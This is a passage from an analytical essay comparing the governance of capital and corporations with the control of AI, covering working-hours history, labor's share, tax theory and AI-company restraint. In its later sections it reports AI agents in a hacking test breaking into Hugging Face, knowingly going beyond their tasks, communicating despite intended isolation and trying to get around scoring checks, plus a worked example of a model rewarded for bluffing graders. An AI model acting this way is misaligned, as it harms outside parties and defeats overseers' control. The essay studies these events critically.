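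California's 2026 law against firing workers on an AI's decision alone applies to ordinary employers. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a broader bill in October 2025, objecting that it would burden businesses that used even harmless tools. Like the directive, the new law leaves the employer responsible for the dismissal and does not treat the AI system as a party that could be held responsible.

Both laws depend on what the human does. In 2023 an appeal court in Amsterdam heard the cases of drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software flagged them for fraud. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that the staff's part in the decisions was little more than symbolic. Luna's recommendation went to people who knew the worker and had only one case to consider. An employee who has to approve 300 dismissals a day while software rates her on speed could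 satisfy the wording of a law without deciding anything.

The Minecraft experiment suggests human review can change how work is rated. The human managers who received the rule-based system's advice still rated 31 percent of the work as advanced, though the system alone gave that rating only 1 percent of the time. They were free to disagree with it, and as far as we know they lost nothing by doing so.

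## How far people have governed capital, in the historical record

Laws and agreements on working hours have a much longer record than the laws on algorithmic management, which are too new to show whether people can control capital. Marx used the length of the working day to illustrate the force of competition.

### Working hours since 1870

Huberman and Minns (2007), in *The times they are not changin'*, compiled annual working hours for 14 countries. Their figures cover full-time production workers up to 1938 and everyone with a job in later years, so part of the fall in hours after 1950 comes from the spread of part-time work.

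| Hours per year | 1870 | 1913 | 1929 | 1950 | 1973 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | 3,483 | 2,841 | 2,229 | 2,404 | 1,851 | 1,547 |
| Germany | 3,284 | 2,723 | 2,128 | 2,372 | 1,808 | 1,463 |
| United Kingdom | 2,755 | 2,656 | 2,257 | 2,112 | 1,919 | 1,653 |
| United States | 3,096 | 2,900 | 2,316 | 2,008 | 1,942 | 1,878 |

OECD figures for 2023 give about 1,340 hours for Germany and 1,800 for the United States, so hours have gone on falling slowly.

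Huberman (2004), in *Working Hours of the World Unite?*, found no race to the bottom in working hours between 1870 and 1913, when international trade was expanding fast. Belgians, who had worked the longest, shortened their year by 18 percent, while the British, who had worked the least, shortened theirs by less than 4 percent. In the 1840s the Home Secretary had feared that English mills could not keep up with rivals on the Continent. Foreign competition may have slowed the fall in British hours, but it did not push them back up.

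Rising pay explains part of the fall in working hours, because people who earn more can afford more time off. In workplace records from 1870 to 1900, Huberman and Minns found that a 10 percent higher wage went with a working week about 1.2 percent, or 40 minutes, shorter. The average European week fell from 66 hours in 1870 to 48 in 1929. At that rate, wages would have had to rise more than tenfold to explain the whole fall, but they rose far less.

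Votes may explain some of the rest. Belgium introduced universal male suffrage in 1893 and then passed a series of laws shortening the working week. Across Europe in the 1890s, Huberman and Minns found shorter hours where more people voted, even when they left Belgium out. They found no such link in Europe over the whole period from 1870, and in North America and Australia higher turnout went with longer hours. Only three European countries had large increases in voting, so this is weak evidence for a general rule. *The Logic of Another Time and Place* (Henning, 2019) uses New Zealand's history to dispute Huberman and Minns's doubts about what legislation could do outside Europe.

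Working hours fell fastest around the First World War. The average European week dropped from 58 hours in 1913 to 48 in 1929, and wages did not rise nearly enough to explain that. Wider voting rights may have helped, since Britain, Germany, Belgium and other countries greatly extended the franchise around the end of the war. But France did not, and it still passed an eight-hour law in 1919, and its week fell from 62 hours in 1913 to 48 in 1929. Governments were also demobilizing armies and had just watched revolutions in Russia and Germany, and many granted the eight-hour day within months of the armistice. The International Labour Organization (ILO) urged it on all countries in 1919. Britain and the United States never ratified the standard, yet their hours fell too, so a treaty can't have been the main cause. American steel companies kept very long shifts until the 1920s, when politicians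 pressed them to shorten the working day and immigration fell sharply.

Working hours can fall without workers having won the reduction. The American average fell to 1,756 hours a year in 1938 because work was scarce and employers shared it out.

Higher productivity made shorter hours possible, but it did not determine which workers got them. Between 1950 and 2000, output per hour more than doubled in the United States, but the working year shrank by only 130 hours, compared with more than 900 in Germany. European unions pressed governments for time off, while American unions mostly bargained for pay. The difference in hours is hard to explain if competition alone sets the working day.

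### Labor's share of income

Workers can gain free time and still receive a smaller share of what they produce. Labor's share is the part of income paid for work rather than ownership. Thomas Piketty's estimates in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* imply that in Britain it was about 60 to 65 percent for most of the 19th century, 75 to 80 percent in the middle of the 20th, and 70 to 75 percent early in the 21st. Piketty attributes much of the rise to the two world wars and the taxes that came with them.

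Labor's share of income has been falling recently. In the American nonfarm business sector it was around 65 percent in the 1950s, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.8 percent in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its series began in 1947. The ILO estimates that the worldwide share fell from 53.0 percent in 2014 to 52.4 percent in 2024. These figures use different definitions, so only the direction is comparable.

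Economists disagree about why labor's share of income has fallen. Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman (2014) attributed about half of the worldwide decline to cheaper machinery. Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers (2020) blamed the weakness of American unions, which once represented about a third of private-sector workers and now represent about 6 percent. David Autor and colleagues (2020) found that sales had shifted toward very profitable companies that spend little of their revenue on labor.

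Suppose one company pays 70 percent of its income to workers and another pays 40 percent. If the two have equal incomes, workers get 55 percent of the total. If the second grows until it has four fifths of the combined income, workers get 46 percent, though neither company has reduced the share it pays. This is selection among firms again, and it can undo workers' gains without any owner trying to reverse them. But it doesn't explain why workers at the growing company get only 40 percent, and the absence of unions may be part of the reason.

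### Why governments court investors

The political scientist Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that business holds a privileged position in every market democracy. Officials' chances of reelection depend on jobs and tax revenue, which in turn depend on investment. A government can forbid a company from polluting a river, but it can't order the company to build a factory, so it has to offer incentives.

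In a later article, "The Market as Prison," Lindblom added that investors punish a government without meaning to. If a new rule lowers expected profits, companies invest less. Unemployment rises, voters blame the government, and the next minister is more careful. This extends the system reading from owners to the state. Erik Olin Wright (2021) thinks nearly everyone shares this dependence, and cites the economist Joan Robinson's remark that the one thing worse than being exploited by capitalism is not being exploited.

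Some people on the left conclude that redistribution is hopeless. *Social Democracy and the Class Struggle* (2025) traces much of the left's pessimism over the past four decades to a popular version of this idea, that the logic of capitalism dooms any attempt to raise labor's share through law or bargaining.

France's experience after 1981 seems to support the pessimists only in part. President François Mitterrand nationalized banks, raised the minimum wage, and gave workers a 39-hour week and a fifth week of paid vacation. Money left the country, he devalued the franc three times, and in 1983 he turned to austerity, but the shorter work week and the extra vacation remained in place.

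Swank (1992), in *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations*, studied 16 rich democracies between 1965 and 1984 and found that low business investment went with cuts in corporate taxes, especially during economic crises. Lindblom would predict this, but a government might also cut taxes in a slump simply to get people to spend.

### A tax that leaves investment alone

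In *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital* (1988), Przeworski and Wallerstein used a formal model to test the theory that the state depends structurally on capital. They concluded that the theory is false once the right taxes are in place, because private investment can continue under almost any division of consumption between owners and workers. But it may be true while owners are waiting for those taxes to take effect.

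The key question is whether a tax changes the reward for investing. Suppose an owner has made £100 of profit. He can take it out and spend it now, or invest it for a year at 10 percent and then spend the proceeds.

| Tax | He can spend now | Or he can spend next year | Reward for waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | £100 | £110 | 10% |
| Half of all profit, invested or not | £50 | £52.50 | 5% |
| Half of uninvested profit | £50 | £55 | 10% |
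| Nothing now, half of uninvested profit from next year | £100 | £55 | −45% |

A tax on all profit takes half of the original £100 and then half of the £5 that the remaining £50 earns, so it halves the reward for waiting. A tax on uninvested profit takes nothing until the owner spends the money. This tax also makes him poorer, but he still gets 10 percent more by waiting than by spending now.

If he takes money out this year at a tax rate of *τ₀*, he keeps 1 − *τ₀* of each pound. If he invests at a return of *r* and takes the money out next year at a rate of *τ₁*, he keeps (1 + *r*)(1 − *τ₁*). Waiting therefore multiplies what he can spend by

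(1 + r)(1 − τ₁) / (1 − τ₀).

The two rates cancel when they are equal, however high they are. At a rate of 75 percent, an owner who used to invest £60 of his £100 and spend £40 could still invest £60, with £30 going to the government to give to workers and £10 left for him. This assumes that he cuts his own spending. To keep spending £40, he would have to take out £160 and run the business down.

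When the second rate is higher, the tax penalizes owners who wait. An expected rise from 50 to 60 percent is enough to turn a 10 percent gain into a 12 percent loss, so owners take their money out before the rate rises. A democracy can hardly avoid this problem, because parties campaign for a tax before they enact it. The government that proposes the tax has to govern during the slump, and it may lose office before investment recovers. Przeworski and Wallerstein therefore preserve a good part of Lindblom's argument. They locate the state's dependence on capital in the transition to the new tax, and a pessimist could reply that every reform involves a transition.

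The effects of two American tax cuts fit the model fairly well. In 2003 Congress sharply cut the tax on dividends, which are profits that companies pay out instead of investing. Danny Yagan (2015) compared companies whose owners got the cut with similar companies whose owners were never subject to the tax, and found no difference in investment. In 2017 Congress cut the tax on corporate profits and let companies deduct the full cost of new equipment immediately. Gabriel Chodorow-Reich, Owen Zidar and Eric Zwick (2024) found that firms with an average-sized tax cut then invested about a fifth more than firms whose taxes hadn't changed.

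### What moves when taxes rise

*Capital Taxation with Open Borders* (Wallerstein and Przeworski, 1995) argues that owners' ability to invest abroad further constrains governments only when investors expect taxes to rise. If a company can deduct what it invests, a government that taxes it at 50 percent in effect pays half the cost of a factory and takes half of the proceeds. The company earns the same return on its own half as it would in an untaxed country, so the tax gives it no reason to leave.

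The reasoning in *Vanishing Tax on Capital Income in the Open Economy* is close to Wallerstein and Przeworski's, although the paper seems to contradict them by identifying conditions under which the best tax on capital income is zero. It holds that a government can efficiently tax away the return on existing capital, but argues against taxing the return on new investment, which they would also exempt.

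Real capital moves less than politicians suggest. In *Why is Capital so Immobile Internationally?*, Gordon and Bovenberg tried to explain an influential 1980 finding that capital moved little between countries. That evidence is old, and money crosses borders more easily now. Recent studies let us separate rich people, who mostly stay where they are, from profits, which companies can move on paper.

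Cristobal Young and colleagues (2016) used the tax records of every American who reported an income of a million dollars. About 2.4 percent of them moved to another state each year, compared with 2.9 percent of the whole population. Katrine Jakobsen and colleagues (2024) estimated that adding one percentage point to the top rate of wealth tax in Scandinavia eventually reduces the number of wealthy taxpayers by about 2 percent. These results come from fairly modest taxes, and much higher taxes might drive out more people.

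The response to a proposed wealth tax in California is a current example of anticipation. In 2025 a health workers' union proposed a one-time 5 percent tax on the wealth of billionaires living in the state on January 1, 2026. Because the date was fixed, leaving after a vote would not avoid the tax. But the union published the plan before that date, and newspapers reported that several technology founders were moving homes or companies out of the state in the last weeks of 2025.

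Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman (2023) estimated that multinational companies shift 36 percent of their foreign profits to tax havens, largely by setting the prices at which one subsidiary sells to another. In *The Starving State*, Stiglitz (2020) recalls campaigning unsuccessfully inside the Clinton administration for a remedy that American states already use among themselves, which is to assign a company's profit to places according to its sales, employees and capital there. More than 130 countries agreed on a minimum corporate tax of 15 percent in 2021, but in January 2026 they accepted an arrangement that exempts American multinationals from the tax's main provisions.

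When one route for avoiding tax closes, particular companies pay tax lawyers to design another. The decisions of these companies and lawyers explain the whole pattern, even though it can look like the goal-directed behavior that capital would have to show to count as an agent.

### AI companies in 2026

AI companies now face the competitive problem that the Staffordshire potters described. In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes Claude, dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

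More than 1,100 employees of AI companies have since asked for help in pacing development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among the companies and cooperation among governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators, the only one of the three measures that a company can adopt alone. That same week, Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* that OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, also wanted a law. A leading company can have selfish reasons for wanting rules that weaker rivals will struggle to meet, and large mills may have welcomed the 1833 act for such reasons.

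Yet OpenAI did hold back three times in 2026. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI then paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, according to Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*. It paused training again in late September and would resume only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. A few days later Reuters, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that the company had dropped the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests in which the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorized to do.

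No law required any of this, so competition did not force OpenAI to release whatever it had. OpenAI may have held back partly because the danger fell on OpenAI itself. A company whose product breaks into other people's computers faces lawsuits, investigations and worried customers, whereas a pottery could damage a child's lungs and still sell the plate. OpenAI was also in a position to wait, since it had begun to release the previous version of Astra at the start of September. On September 29, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report, *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation*, which gives no sign that the company expected its investors to leave.

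OpenAI's rivals kept going. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on September 22, and Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on September 30. The agreement that six technology companies signed at the White House on September 29 is voluntary. The cotton manufacturers of Blackburn also restrained themselves for a while, by keeping to shorter hours. By early October 2026 OpenAI's restraint had lasted weeks, too short a time to tell whether it could survive losing customers to a competitor.

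### Who did the constraining

People have often constrained capital, usually by binding all competing firms at once. Those who demanded these constraints could generally strike or vote. Each of these generalizations has exceptions.

Single firms have sometimes improved hours or pay before their competitors did. Henry Ford cut his factory's day from nine hours to eight in 1914 and roughly doubled the basic wage. But workers had been quitting so fast that he had to hire several for each job he wanted to keep filled, and his profits rose after the change. The cereal maker W. K. Kellogg is a better counterexample. He introduced a six-hour day in 1930 to spread work among more people, and some of his company's employees kept it until 1985. The company's famous brand and comfortable profits gave it room to do this that a small pottery lacked.

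A government can also constrain capital without anyone's vote. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the stock market listing of the finance company Ant Group, which would have been the largest in history, two days before it was due. Ant's founder, one of the richest people in China, could not prevent this. Ordinary Chinese people did not gain any control, so a state's power over owners does not prove that the public has power over the state or the owners.

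Sweden is the most troubling case, because workers there had both votes and strong unions. In 1976 the main union federation, which included most manual workers, proposed that large companies issue new shares worth a fifth of their profits each year to union-run funds. Within a few decades the funds would have owned much of Swedish industry. Employers campaigned against the plan, the Social Democrats passed a much weaker version in 1983, and the next center-right government abolished it. Swedish workers could not win ownership even though they had won shorter hours and generous pensions. Labor's falling share of income in other democracies also suggests that the vote alone is not enough to govern capital.

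People have sometimes constrained an industry on behalf of others who had no leverage over it. In 1987 governments agreed in the Montreal Protocol to limit the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, largely for the benefit of people not yet born. A few companies made most of these chemicals, and the largest, DuPont, was already working on substitutes. The children who worked in the potteries had no vote and their employers could easily replace them, but Parliament brought their work under the Factory Acts in 1864, after inspectors had documented it and twenty-six of the employers had asked for a law.

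## Corporations as slow AI, and what an analogy can prove

Factory laws and the Montreal Protocol both worked by restraining companies. Several writers think a company is the closest thing people have yet built to the AI they fear. A company is more plausibly an agent than capital or the market is, because its board can compare two plans and choose one. But even if every company is an agent, capital as a whole need not be, as the example of the two mills showed.

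Writers have compared AI to corporations to argue that fear of AI is misplaced, to predict what AI will do, and to classify both as the same kind of human invention. Each use depends on different facts, so the analogy can work for one without working for the others.

### Fear of AI as a self-portrait

Chiang (2017), in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, starts from Elon Musk's example of an AI built to pick strawberries. The AI keeps improving itself until it covers the Earth in strawberry fields, and humanity dies out as a side effect. Chiang thinks technologists believe this story because they know companies that grow as fast as they can and destroy their competitors. He argues that they could just as easily have imagined a superintelligence that spends all its time proving theorems, but they imagined "no-holds-barred capitalism" and so made "a devil in their own image."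 He worries more about the market power of Google, Facebook and Amazon.

The machine in Musk's story lacks what Chiang calls insight, the ability to step back and consider whether what you are doing is a good idea. He used to find it odd that a machine able to end civilization would lack something most adults have, until he realized that corporations lack it too. The people in charge of them are presumably capable of insight, he writes, but capitalism doesn't reward them for using it. The comparison makes Musk's story easier to believe, though Chiang doesn't draw that conclusion. If intelligent people can pursue a goal for years without acting on their doubts, intelligence alone would not stop a machine from doing the same.

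The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2018), in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*, objects to the form of the argument. He points out that fusion power plants would resemble stars, but nobody concludes that stars are the real fusion power plants and that people will never build one. If two things work in similar ways, the existence of one makes the other more plausible. He also distrusts attempts to explain a fear by the character of the person who has it. In his example, a woman says her husband hates their children, an amateur therapist decides she is projecting her own feelings onto him, and the husband turns out to be abusing the children.

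Chiang's argument undermines the fear of AI only if that fear came from the experience of running companies and the people who have it lack other reasons for it. The history doesn't fit that origin well. Alexander answers that the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the worry before any technology billionaire took it up. Compact traces versions of the Singularity back further, to the mid-century computing pioneers John von Neumann and I. J. Good. Even if the fear did have a bad origin, the fact that people have it would not be evidence for it, but it could still be correct.

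One of Alexander's readers, komponisto, replied that Chiang's subject is capitalism and that he only borrows AI to describe it. That is true of most of the essay, which ends by asking companies to behave better, but not of the passage where Chiang says fears of AI needn't reflect a real threat and reveal only that technologists can't see moderation as a virtue. He later made a more direct case. According to Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*, he examined the assumptions behind the idea that programs will design ever better versions of themselves, and found the idea less plausible the more he looked. An argument of that kind could show that the danger is unreal, regardless of who believes in it or why.

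Some Marxist critics have tried to debunk the fear in another way. In an open letter in March 2023, the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to pause training their largest systems for six months, and complained of an "out-of-control race." The critics answer with Langdon Winner's claim in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) that "behind modernization are always the modernizers," and with Marx's point that a master stands behind the machines in a factory. On this view, people who say that humanity has lost control of AI are mistaking their own lack of control for everybody's, when a small number of executives and governments decide what to build and how fast. Saudi crown prince Mohammed bin Salman, for example, chose to plan the new city of Neom around AI.

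This is a fair correction to talk of AI developing by itself, and it supports the owners' reading. But it doesn't show that any of these people could stop without losing to a rival, which the Staffordshire masters said they could not do. It also doesn't show that the people involved in AI control what a system does once it is running. Somebody at OpenAI decided to test its agents' hacking ability, but that doesn't mean anybody decided the agents should break into Hugging Face.

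### Corporations as a precedent

In a talk to a hackers' congress in Leipzig, Stross described corporations as "very old, very slow" AIs. He said they appeared no earlier than 1553 and no later than 1844, the year Parliament let anyone register a company for a fee. He wanted to use their history to predict how the new kind of AI would behave.

Stross argues that every company has to bring in revenue, whatever it makes, or it will go bankrupt or a bigger company will take it over. Usually it earns the money by pursuing its stated goal, but sometimes it changes its surroundings to make money instead. Car makers lobbied for laws that favored cars over buses and trams, and about 1.25 million people a year were dying in road accidents when he spoke. Governments did force the industry to make cars safer, but he thinks regulators tend to fail in one of two ways. Some come from the industry they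 oversee, because few other people understand it. Ajit Pai, a former lawyer for the telephone company Verizon, was then running the American agency that regulates it. Other regulators act too late. A European rule on website cookies would have been useful in the mid-1990s, but it came in 2011, when companies already had other ways to track people. Stross expects software to make both problems worse.

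Boing Boing (2017) presented Stross's talk as making Chiang's point, that business leaders project their fear of their own companies onto computers. Stross does call Musk's alarm "mirror blind," but his forecast about regulators could be correct even if Musk is right about AI.

Others have drawn opposite forecasts from similar history. Makrehchi (2025), in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, concludes that disruptive technologies have always become governable through new norms and institutions. In a video about artificial general intelligence, *Why not just think of AGI like a corporation*, Robert Miles describes three groups who accept that corporations resemble misaligned superintelligences. One group wants much tighter control of corporations. Another sees how much richer corporations have made people and stops worrying about AI. A third hopes to learn how to control AI from the ways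 societies control companies. All three start from the same resemblance, so we can't use it to decide which of them is right. To predict AI's behavior from a company's, we need to know what caused the company's behavior and have evidence that the same cause operates in AI.

The view that AI will be harmless because corporations have been tolerable also assumes that corporations are about as intelligent as the machines people fear. Yudkowsky denies this in Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*. Thousands of engineers can design a far better airliner than any one of them could, because they can divide the job. But in 2010 a company the size of Microsoft could have played Go little better than its strongest player. In 1999 the chess champion Garry Kasparov beat a team of more than 50,000 people, who voted on each of their moves.

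Miles built a simple model of a company that asks everyone for an idea and uses the best one. Suppose the quality of each person's ideas varies around an average of 100 with a standard deviation of 20. The best of ten ideas then averages about 131, the best of a hundred about 150, and the best of a thousand about 165. (Miles reports smaller gains, which don't match the spread he states, but they flatten out in the same way.) For *n* people, the average quality of the best idea can't exceed

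100 + 20√(2 ln n).

The square root and the logarithm both slow the growth. To double its largest possible gain, a company of a hundred people would have to grow to 100 million. Miles notes that even this overestimates companies, because colleagues tend to think alike and somebody has to recognize the best idea. When the program AlphaGo played its most famous move against Lee Sedol in 2016, an expert commentator thought it was a mistake, so a committee of experts would probably have rejected it.

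The model leaves out the division of labor, where companies do best. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* therefore concedes that companies come closest to what Bostrom calls collective superintelligence, though Bostrom reserved the term for systems much more powerful than any existing human group.

A company can do harm without being brilliant, but Yudkowsky also argues that the people inside it limit what it will do for profit. If a company arranged the murder of a rival's chief executive, the shareholders would get much of the benefit, while the managers who arranged it would risk prison. Even the people in a tobacco company would refuse to help destroy themselves. Companies have therefore seldom pursued profit against the interests of everyone inside them, so their record can't show what a system without people inside it would do.

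### One family of inventions

In *Behold the AI shoggoth*, Farrell and Shalizi (2023) respond to an internet joke that draws language models as shoggoths, the shapeless monsters in H. P. Lovecraft's fiction that were made as servants and rebelled. They accept the comparison but argue that markets and bureaucracies are shoggoths too. A longer version, *Shoggoths amongst us* (Farrell, 2023), explains that these systems all make something manageable by summarizing it and leaving most of it out. A battery maker doesn't need to know how anyone mines lithium, because the price sums up what matters to him, a point Hayek made about tin. An official sums up a family's circumstances by putting it in a category, and an opinion poll reduces a public to percentages. A language model condenses an enormous body of writing into numbers that it can use to produce new text. Farrell adds that none of these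 systems is intelligent or able to make choices on its own behalf.

This family is worth defining because what its members share helps to explain what they do. The historian William Cronon describes how grain merchants in 19th-century Chicago sorted wheat into a few broad grades so that people could trade it without inspecting every load. Grain elevator owners could then buy poor wheat cheaply, mix in just enough good wheat to reach the higher grade, and keep the difference in price. Farmers felt cheated but found it hard to explain how. Similarly, a language model that summarizes 10,000 public comments on a new road may report the most common complaints and drop the one from a resident who knows about a buried gas pipe. The comparison is useful because it leads us to ask what each summary leaves out and who benefits.

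Farrell and Shalizi also use the family to put the Singularity in the past. In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone* (2010), Shalizi wrote that the Singularity was the industrial revolution and was over by the end of 1918. Technology had grown unpredictably and had transformed how people lived and thought. In a passage that The New Atlantis quotes, he wrote that the period had also produced "vast, inhuman distributed systems of information-processing, communication and control," such as the self-regulating market.

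Farrell concludes that anyone who understands this will stop worrying about a future Singularity. But one upheaval doesn't rule out another, and the earlier one is not reassuring. Nine-year-olds worked in the drying rooms of Staffordshire during it, and by Shalizi's dates it ended with a world war. Farrell partly concedes this when he writes that machine learning won't overturn us "any more (or any less)" than markets, bureaucracy and democracy already have.

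The family resemblance also can't show that AI systems are not agents. Compact quotes a newer paper by Farrell and Shalizi, "AI as Social Technology," which calls it a "category error" to think of large models as "self-motivated agents in the making." That is reasonable for a model that only continues a text. But developers now put such models inside programs that plan a series of steps, use tools and respond to the results, as Luna did when it advertised jobs and interviewed applicants. The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *Before ChatGPT, There Were Markets, Ministries, & Meritocracies*, accepts the family resemblance but thinks AI systems are fast, adaptive and "potentially" autonomous.

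Farrell and Shalizi could reply that Andon Labs gave Luna its goal, but a hired shop manager also gets her goal from someone else and is still an agent. Shalizi's *On Shoggothim* (2023) also weakens their case, because it puts the corporation and the state in the same family as the market. A company's board can make decisions, which a market can't, so a member of that family may still be an agent. A language model on its own may be more like a system of prices, and a program that uses one to run a shop may be more like a company. To find out, we would have to study what the program does when something blocks its plan.

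### From regulators to graders

Stross's example of Verizon's former lawyer suggests that AI systems may gain influence over the people who are supposed to check them, as companies often do.

Belonging to the family Farrell and Shalizi describe doesn't support this inference, because prices also summarize knowledge and don't try to influence anyone. The relevant family would be narrower, with only members that benefit from an inspector's approval, such as restaurants, schoolchildren and many AI systems in training.

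A skeptic like Chiang might say that executives expect AI to manipulate its overseers only because their own companies manipulate theirs. That would undermine the expectation if the executives had no other reason for it, but the way developers train AI systems could give them one.

Whether we can expect the same of AI depends on why companies gain this influence. One reason is that a regulator may hope for a well-paid job in the industry. This is grounds to expect AI companies to influence their regulators, but not to expect it of AI systems, which have no jobs to offer. Another reason is that a company that satisfies its inspectors prospers whether or not it is safe. Similarly, training an AI system by grading its answers can reward it for satisfying the graders, whether or not it is safe.

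Suppose a system can answer 80 of 100 questions correctly and earns a point for each answer that its graders accept. If it answers "I don't know" to the other 20, it scores 80. If it bluffs and the graders believe half of the bluffs, it scores 90, and training will reinforce bluffing. But if the graders also take off two points for every bluff they catch, bluffing scores only 70, and training will reinforce honesty. What the system learns depends on how many bluffs the graders catch and how heavily they penalize them, and a laboratory can measure both without relying on an analogy to corporations.

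## Where the comparison between capital and AI breaks down

Developers shape AI systems by grading them, but nobody has shaped capital that way. This is one of several differences that limit what we can learn about AI from the history of capital. Some make AI easier to control than capital has been, while others make it harder.

### People who can refuse

Capital has only ever acted through people. Weavers ran the looms, overseers set the pace and constables guarded the gates, and any of them could refuse.

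Suppose a country's output is proportional to its effective labor raised to the power 0.7, where effective labor counts all the work that people and AI systems do. If people do all of it and half of them stop, output falls by about 38 percent (1 − 0.5^0.7). If AI does 95 percent of the work and half of the human workers stop, effective labor falls by only 2.5 percent and output by 1.8 percent. Even if every human worker stopped, output would fall by only 3.5 percent.

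An employer could sit out such a strike for years if AI can do the strikers' jobs. But if the last 5 percent of the work includes repairing high-voltage cables, and only people can do that, a strike by the repair crews could black out the country, including the computers that run the AI. People's leverage then depends mainly on whether anything can replace them.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole societies. It argues that economies and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but mostly because both need human work to function. By its figures, about 60 percent of American national income goes to workers, so they have money to spend and companies make what they want. Governments that depend on taxes have a reason to educate taxpayers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI took over these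 jobs, governments and companies would have less reason to serve people, even if every AI system did what its operator asked and none sought power.

Kulveit and colleagues cite "rentier states" as a partial precedent. The governments of these states live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens. The precedent is mixed, since Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that redistribution would be enough, because citizens would depend on the government for their income while the government no longer depended on their work.

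In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) models this dependence as bargaining. In this model, an AI that doesn't care about people leaves them resources only in order to keep the output their cooperation adds or to avoid damage they could do. Suppose AI makes resources four times as productive in people's hands, so that a quarter of everything gives them the standard of living they had before. If they can't threaten damage, they can bargain for that quarter only if their cooperation accounts for more than a quarter of the AI's output. In the strike example it accounts for 3.5 percent, so AI would have to make resources about 28 times as productive before people could bargain for their old standard of living. If their work added nothing, no rise in productivity would be enough.

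Mohseni also shows that groups who can replace one another gain nothing from being needed, because each undercuts the rest. The cable repairers would have to act together to gain anything from it. He assumes, without claiming to prove it, that AI will depend less on people as it becomes more capable.

The essay *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people who lose their wages may still own capital. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to owners, and those owners are human. On this view, the likely result is extreme concentration of wealth and power among a few people. The essay's guess is that humanity as a whole losing power to technically aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either that concentration or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. This is a strong objection to the claim that all of humanity would lose power, but people who own no capital could still lose theirs.

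Matthew Barnett, commenting on a forum post of the paper by Kulveit (2025), questioned whether a peaceful loss of power would be bad. He pointed out that the aristocracy lost influence through the industrial revolution and few people regret it. But the aristocrats lost influence to other people, and their children could find jobs in the new economy. Neither may be true for people who lose influence to AI.

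Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, complains that scenarios of this kind show a society sliding toward disaster without meaningful opposition. He expects people to organize against AI before it fully arrives, and thinks anticipation alone could cause a major upheaval. The long campaign for the ten-hour day supports his view. But the mill workers in that campaign had leverage because they could stop the mills, and opponents of AI will have less of that kind of leverage the longer they wait.

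For now, AI depends on people about as much as a cotton mill did. People build its chips and power stations, and pay for its services out of their wages. AI may come to depend on people less than capital has, but that is a forecast. If it came true, people would lose one of the main ways they have restrained capital.

### Where the goals come from

Competition shapes firms loosely and slowly. When a mill fails, its good habits disappear along with its bad ones. In the earlier example of two groups of firms, ten years of selection raised the faster-growing group's share of capital only from 50 to 55 percent.

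Training acts directly on the AI system. A program repeatedly scores what the model does and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Elster demanded a feedback loop from a benefit back to the practice that produces it, and in training, engineers wrote that loop and can show how it runs. Explaining a model's behavior by what training rewarded is therefore much better supported than explaining the Factory Acts by what capital needed.

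We still can't infer what the model will pursue from the reward alone. Suppose a company trains an AI system to help customers and rewards it whenever a customer clicks "solved." One system might learn to solve problems and another to get people to click the button. If customers in training click only when their problem is solved, the two systems earn the same score. They behave differently once they meet customers who will click just to end the conversation.

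The break-in at Hugging Face during OpenAI's hacking test in July 2026 shows how hard it is to tell what an AI system has learned to pursue. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how a program would score them. METR believes they spent days trying to get around a check that OpenAI had never built. They were apparently pursuing a good score under the scoring they imagined, which is neither what OpenAI wanted nor quite what its test rewarded.

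According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to record such incidents and find out what "motives" were behind them and how training produced those motives. Researchers wouldn't need these investigations if they could infer a system's goals from its training.

AI developers have one advantage over anyone who has tried to govern capital, because they choose what to reward and can change it, whereas nobody chose growth as the standard by which firms survive. But to use this advantage well, developers have to find out what the model learned from the last reward.

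### Plans

Each mill owner could plan for his own mill, but nobody planned for all the mills together, so two owners could both buy new looms and end up no richer. AI agents may be able to plan together. OpenAI had meant to keep its agents apart during the July test, but METR found that roughly 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, although they recognized that it lay outside their tasks. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and agents that accepted them often passed parts on to others. Some put their own tasks at risk by running experiments to get information for the group.

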